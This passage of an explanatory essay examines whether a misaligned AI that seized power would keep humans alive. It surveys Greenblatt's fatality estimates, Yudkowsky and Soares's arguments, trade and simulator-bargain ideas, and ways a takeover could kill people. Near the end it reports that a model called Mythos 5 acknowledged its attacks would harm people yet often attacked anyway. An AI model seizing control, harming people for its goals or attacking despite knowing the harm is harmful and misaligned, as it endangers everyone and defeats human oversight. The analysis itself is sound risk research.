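| A limited task, with a penalty for changing the world | No, if the penalty works | Whether the penalty covers distant places and late times |
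| Anything good enough | Unclear | Which acceptable plan it finds first |
| Never to disturb other worlds itself | No | Whether it can act through others |
| As few disturbed worlds as possible | Yes, if it needs to guard them | Whether anyone else would settle them |
| A limited goal that a rival threatens | Quite possibly | Whether expanding protects the goal better than bargaining |
| A limited goal, with doubts about whether the world is real | Probably not | What it thinks the simulators want |

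## Would humans on Earth survive an AI's expansion?

If an AI filled the cosmos with worthless things, the result would be either the Earth reserve or extinction with expansion, depending on what it did with Earth. In *AI's Will Save Us All*, the physicist Frank Tipler (2015) expects AIs to leave Earth alone because they will have so much else. He argues that people can live only in a thin shell of oxygen around a small planet, whereas AIs "will leave the Earth, and never look back". He compares this to our ancestors leaving the East African Rift Valley, and asks whether anyone wants to go back. But millions of people live in the valley today, so a species can spread beyond a place and still use it. Tipler also says that AIs might take other planets apart. He separately expects AIs not to hurt us because they will be "born" with the non-violent attitude of scientists, but that reason concerns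 their values and doesn't depend on how many resources space has.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares replied to Tipler that an AI could use both space and Earth, even if it found computers easier to cool in space. Earth would be more tempting early in the AI's expansion than later. At their figure of 100 million joules per square meter, the living matter on Earth's 150 trillion square meters of land holds about 1.5 × 10²² joules. That is about 25 years of humanity's present energy use, which could be very useful to an AI that had only just taken over. The Sun gives off the same amount in about 40 microseconds, so it would add very little to the supply of an AI that had surrounded the Sun with collectors.

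By then, people would have to worry about the dark. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky asks what it would cost such an AI to leave a gap in its collectors so that sunlight could still reach us. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with area πr², where r is Earth's radius. At Earth's distance, d, sunlight has spread over a sphere with area 4πd². Earth's share is therefore:

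πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)²

Earth has a radius of 6.4 million meters and is 150 billion meters from the Sun, so it receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light, as Yudkowsky says. He compares asking an AI to leave Earth this sunlight to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion, for $77. Arnault wouldn't send you the money just because he could easily afford it.

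Yudkowsky says this proves little. Arnault might happily spend $77 on something he wanted. Even if he spent his fortune at random, $77 at a time, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion purchases, and there are many more possible purchases than that. Similarly, the fact that Earth's sunlight is a tiny share of the Sun's output doesn't help us if the AI has no wish to spare it. If the AI did want to keep us alive, it could spare even less. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 billion watts, roughly 1 part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. (Growing food would take a good deal more.) The equivalent share of Arnault's fortune is less than a twentieth of a cent.

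### Three ways to die

Ryan Greenblatt thinks that a misaligned AI would probably have some wish to use resources to keep humans alive. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he considers three ways a takeover could kill people. The AI might kill them to win power or keep it, and failed attempts along the way might kill many more. Its industry might kill them as a by-product, for instance by boiling the oceans. Or it might want to kill them, or to do something equivalent, such as rewiring everyone's brain to approve of the AI.

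Even a slight preference for keeping people alive could stop an AI from killing them as a side effect of its industry, though not if it had to kill them to win. Once the AI is secure, sparing people would take little time and few resources. Greenblatt expects it to delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year, and estimates the loss at well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually have. This is consistent with the rate at which galaxies move out of reach, since a month's delay loses about 1 part in 66 billion of them.

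An AI that cared only slightly about humans might wreck the planet and keep survivors in shelters instead of preserving Earth as a reserve. It might also scan their brains and run them as software, which Greenblatt thinks could take as little as a trillionth of its resources. Preserving Earth would take more than either, though probably still less than a billionth.

He also lists cases in which an AI's slight wish to save us would not be enough. An impatient AI might care a lot about a month's delay. An AI might never get around to saving us, as human organizations rarely carry out tiny priorities that have little to do with their main work. And if several AIs were racing to build up their industries, one that slowed down for our sake might lose a large share of everything to the others. In a comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano calls this kind of conflict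 the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. A few days' delay hardly changes the total that AIs get, but it could change which of them gets it.

### One person's numbers

Greenblatt gives estimates for each cause of death, all on the assumption that misaligned AIs have taken over:

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's industry | 15% | A 25% chance that a high fraction of people die, including the cases of extinction |
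| A wish to kill or alter people | 4% | An 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if industry doesn't cause extinction | About 25% of people on average, on the same condition |

Simply adding the chances of extinction gives 24 percent, and treating them as independent gives about 22 percent. Greenblatt rounds the total to 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die on average, so the expected share of people who die is:

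25% + 0.35 × 75% ≈ 51%

Greenblatt rounds this to 50 percent. These figures are personal judgments, and he describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. The figures also depend on his definitions. He counts humanity as extinct if the takeover leads to the death of every human within 300 years, but he doesn't count people as dead if they agreed to become software.

Greenblatt estimates a 75 percent chance that somebody survives, but his figures don't give the chance of an Earth reserve, the test case in which nobody dies and everyone lives comfortably for good. On his figures, about a third of people die even when humanity survives. Some of the survivors may be in shelters, and some AIs might take over without expanding at all.

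John Clark Levin, replying in 2026, expects far more deaths and estimates that a takeover would kill about 89 percent of people on average. He thinks AI will probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone, because it is hard to kill about half. If people saw that the oceans were about to boil, they would fight back desperately, and the AI would either lose or decide to exterminate them. Defenses also tend to fail all at once. Hospitals keep deaths down in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, after which deaths can rise more than tenfold. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

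Levin may well be right that outcomes in the middle are unlikely, but that doesn't tell us which extreme to expect. If an AI were equally likely to kill everyone and no one, the expected share of deaths would be 50 percent, as Greenblatt says. Levin's higher figure depends on the claim that resistance would lead the AI to exterminate us. Soares gives a similar reason: people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and killing them would be easier than watching them forever. Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilization could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion by devoting much less than a trillionth of its resources to security. An AI with no concern for us would still have a reason to kill us to save those resources, but one with a little concern could use them to guard against us instead.

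Levin's other objection applies to everyone who calculates these losses in galaxies. He says that AIs that defy people today have usually lapsed into a delusional or malicious persona. An AI in that state might kill everyone even if it lost a great deal by doing so.

### How slight caring can lose

Even an AI that cared about us and reasoned perfectly might decide that sparing us wasn't worth delaying its expansion. A reader of Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that loses 1 unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units for each star it uses. For this AI, killing 8 billion people would be as bad as losing 8 million stars. The reader takes this to mean that the AI would give up a small part of the cosmos to spare us.

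The AI wouldn't accept a month's delay to spare people on Earth. The reachable universe contains at least 10²¹ stars, so the delay would lose at least 15 billion of them, nearly 2,000 times as many as the AI would sacrifice for us. It would accept a delay of at most about 23 minutes. If sparing people takes longer than that, the AI will kill them, although it would have spared them if only a thousand stars had been at stake. This reverses Tipler's argument. If an AI values every star equally, a richer cosmos puts people on Earth in more danger, because each month of delay loses more stars.

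Greenblatt instead measures how much an AI cares by the share of its resources it would give up, so an AI that would give up a billionth of them to keep people alive would do so whether it had a thousand stars or 10²¹. People often seem to care in this way. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is only about $100 a year, and most societies would spend much more than that on preserving the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. But people want many different things, and the more they spend on one of them, the less they gain by spending more on it. An AI that only wanted as many digits of pi as possible would not have this reason to set aside a share for something else.

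An AI might also refuse to kill people, much as Thorstad won't rob a bank however useful the money would be. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that people probably wouldn't want to let an existing civilization of intelligent octopuses die out, and that AIs trained on human writing might feel much the same about us. It would be enough for the AI to object to destroying beings who already exist, even if it didn't think humans were the best use of matter.

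### How likely is the right kind of caring?

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs will care about us in a way that helps. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they suppose for the sake of argument that an AI picks up millions of preferences from its training, including one for "free people getting what they want". They expect the other preferences to distort this one. People who want to conserve nature might remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might alter them to suit its other preferences. Or it might decide that all animals count as people almost equally, and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal.

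In other examples, the AI governs people by the values of the 2020s forever, or steers their development toward something it prefers. Yudkowsky and Soares say that these are illustrations, not predictions. People survive in several of the examples, so they give more reason to doubt that people would live well than to expect extinction. The examples make the Earth reserve look unlikely mainly because that test case requires lasting comfort.

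In his reply to Christiano, Soares comes closer to Greenblatt's view. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans. But he expects such an AI to build an improved imitation of humanity, which he counts as killing us. Greenblatt would probably call this killing too, since he counts drastic changes that people didn't agree to as death. They disagree about how often an AI that cared a little would leave people as they are.

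### Reasons that need no kindness

An AI might keep people alive because they were useful to it. Under the law of comparative advantage, both sides could gain from trade even if the AI were better than us at everything. Yudkowsky illustrates the law with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, the more productive country needs 26 hours of labor and the other needs 50. If each makes more of what it is relatively good at and they trade, they need only 25 and 45 hours.

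The law of comparative advantage assumes that both countries survive and keep their land. Suppose people can produce 5 units of something the AI wants from a piece of land, and the AI's machines could produce 50 from the same land and sunlight. The AI could gain at most 5 units by trading, so it does better by taking the land. Horses could still pull carts after people had cars, but their work wasn't always worth the price of their hay. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* also concludes that trade benefits people who already have some other protection but doesn't protect them by itself.

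People don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want. AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* estimates that a colony that understood us could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day. An AI could talk to us, so it wouldn't face this obstacle. Soares answers that a sufficiently capable AI could take a person apart and build a better trading partner from the same atoms.

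Perhaps people could bargain with the AI while they could still shut it down, and let it grow in return for a share of the universe. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* that a superintelligence would have no reason to honor the deal, because nobody could punish it for cheating. Two superintelligences might be better able to trust each other. Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, designed a program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Any two FairBots cooperate, even if written in different programming languages. But people can't read an AI's mind well enough to prove anything like this, so they couldn't tell whether an AI would keep its word.

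Greenblatt suggests that an expanding AI could meet alien civilizations, and that some of them might reward it for having kept humans alive. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would record people's brains and sell the records to aliens. Such sales would give the AI a reason to preserve the information in our brains, but not necessarily to leave anyone alive on Earth.

The strangest proposal involves payment from simulators. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces the idea to a message that Rolf Nelson posted in 2007. In Christiano's version, a civilization that kept control of its own AIs could simulate others that wrongly believe they have won, and give resources to those that behave kindly. An AI that has just taken over can't be sure that it isn't in one of these simulations. Let s be the probability that it is, r the reward for sparing people, and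 c the cost of sparing them in the real world, with r and c both measured as shares of the reachable universe. The AI should spare people if:

s × r > (1 − s) × c

If sparing us takes a month, c is about 1 in 66 billion. A reward of a millionth of the reachable universe would then be enough if the AI put the chance that it was in such a simulation above about 1 in 66,000.

The inequality is easy to satisfy only if someone is willing to reward the AI for sparing humans. Soares has argued that this sort of decision theory won't save us, and the reader who imagined the AI with 1,000 units per star thinks that civilizations like ours may keep control of their AIs too rarely to have much to offer. The AI also has to care about rewards outside what may be a simulation, and an AI interested only in the world it sees would ignore them. Greenblatt adds that someone might reward an AI for harming people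 as part of a threat, which could be worse than death.

### The premise that divides them

*Resources for Chapter 5*, part of Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement, gives two main reasons to expect that humans would not survive. Humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about us even slightly. Greenblatt accepts something very close to the first reason, agreeing that an AI with complete power and no motive to keep humans alive would kill everyone, most likely as a by-product of its industry. Both sides also agree that losing the cosmos would be terrible even if people survived on Earth, though whether that alone is an existential catastrophe depends on the value question.

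Greenblatt and a reader of his notes disagree about whether an AI that had taken over would probably have a motive to keep existing people alive, either because it cared about them or because it would get something in return. Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a small motive at about 85 percent, and the chance that it would be enough at 80 to 85 percent. Using 85 percent for both gives about a 72 percent chance that the AI's industry spares most people. The reader puts the chance of even a little caring at no more than 10 to 15 percent, including any that comes from trade with aliens or other humans. With the rest of Greenblatt's reasoning unchanged, that lowers the chance of being spared to between 9 and 13 percent. No other plausible change to his figures would make nearly as much difference.

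Christiano could imagine a chance as low as 50 percent that an AI cares a little about humans, but not as low as 10 percent, because he knows of no intelligent system that would reliably not care at all. Today's models express concern for people, but this is weak evidence about what they would do with power. In simulated replays of the 2026 incident, Mythos 5 said, when asked, that its attacks would harm real people, but it often attacked anyway.
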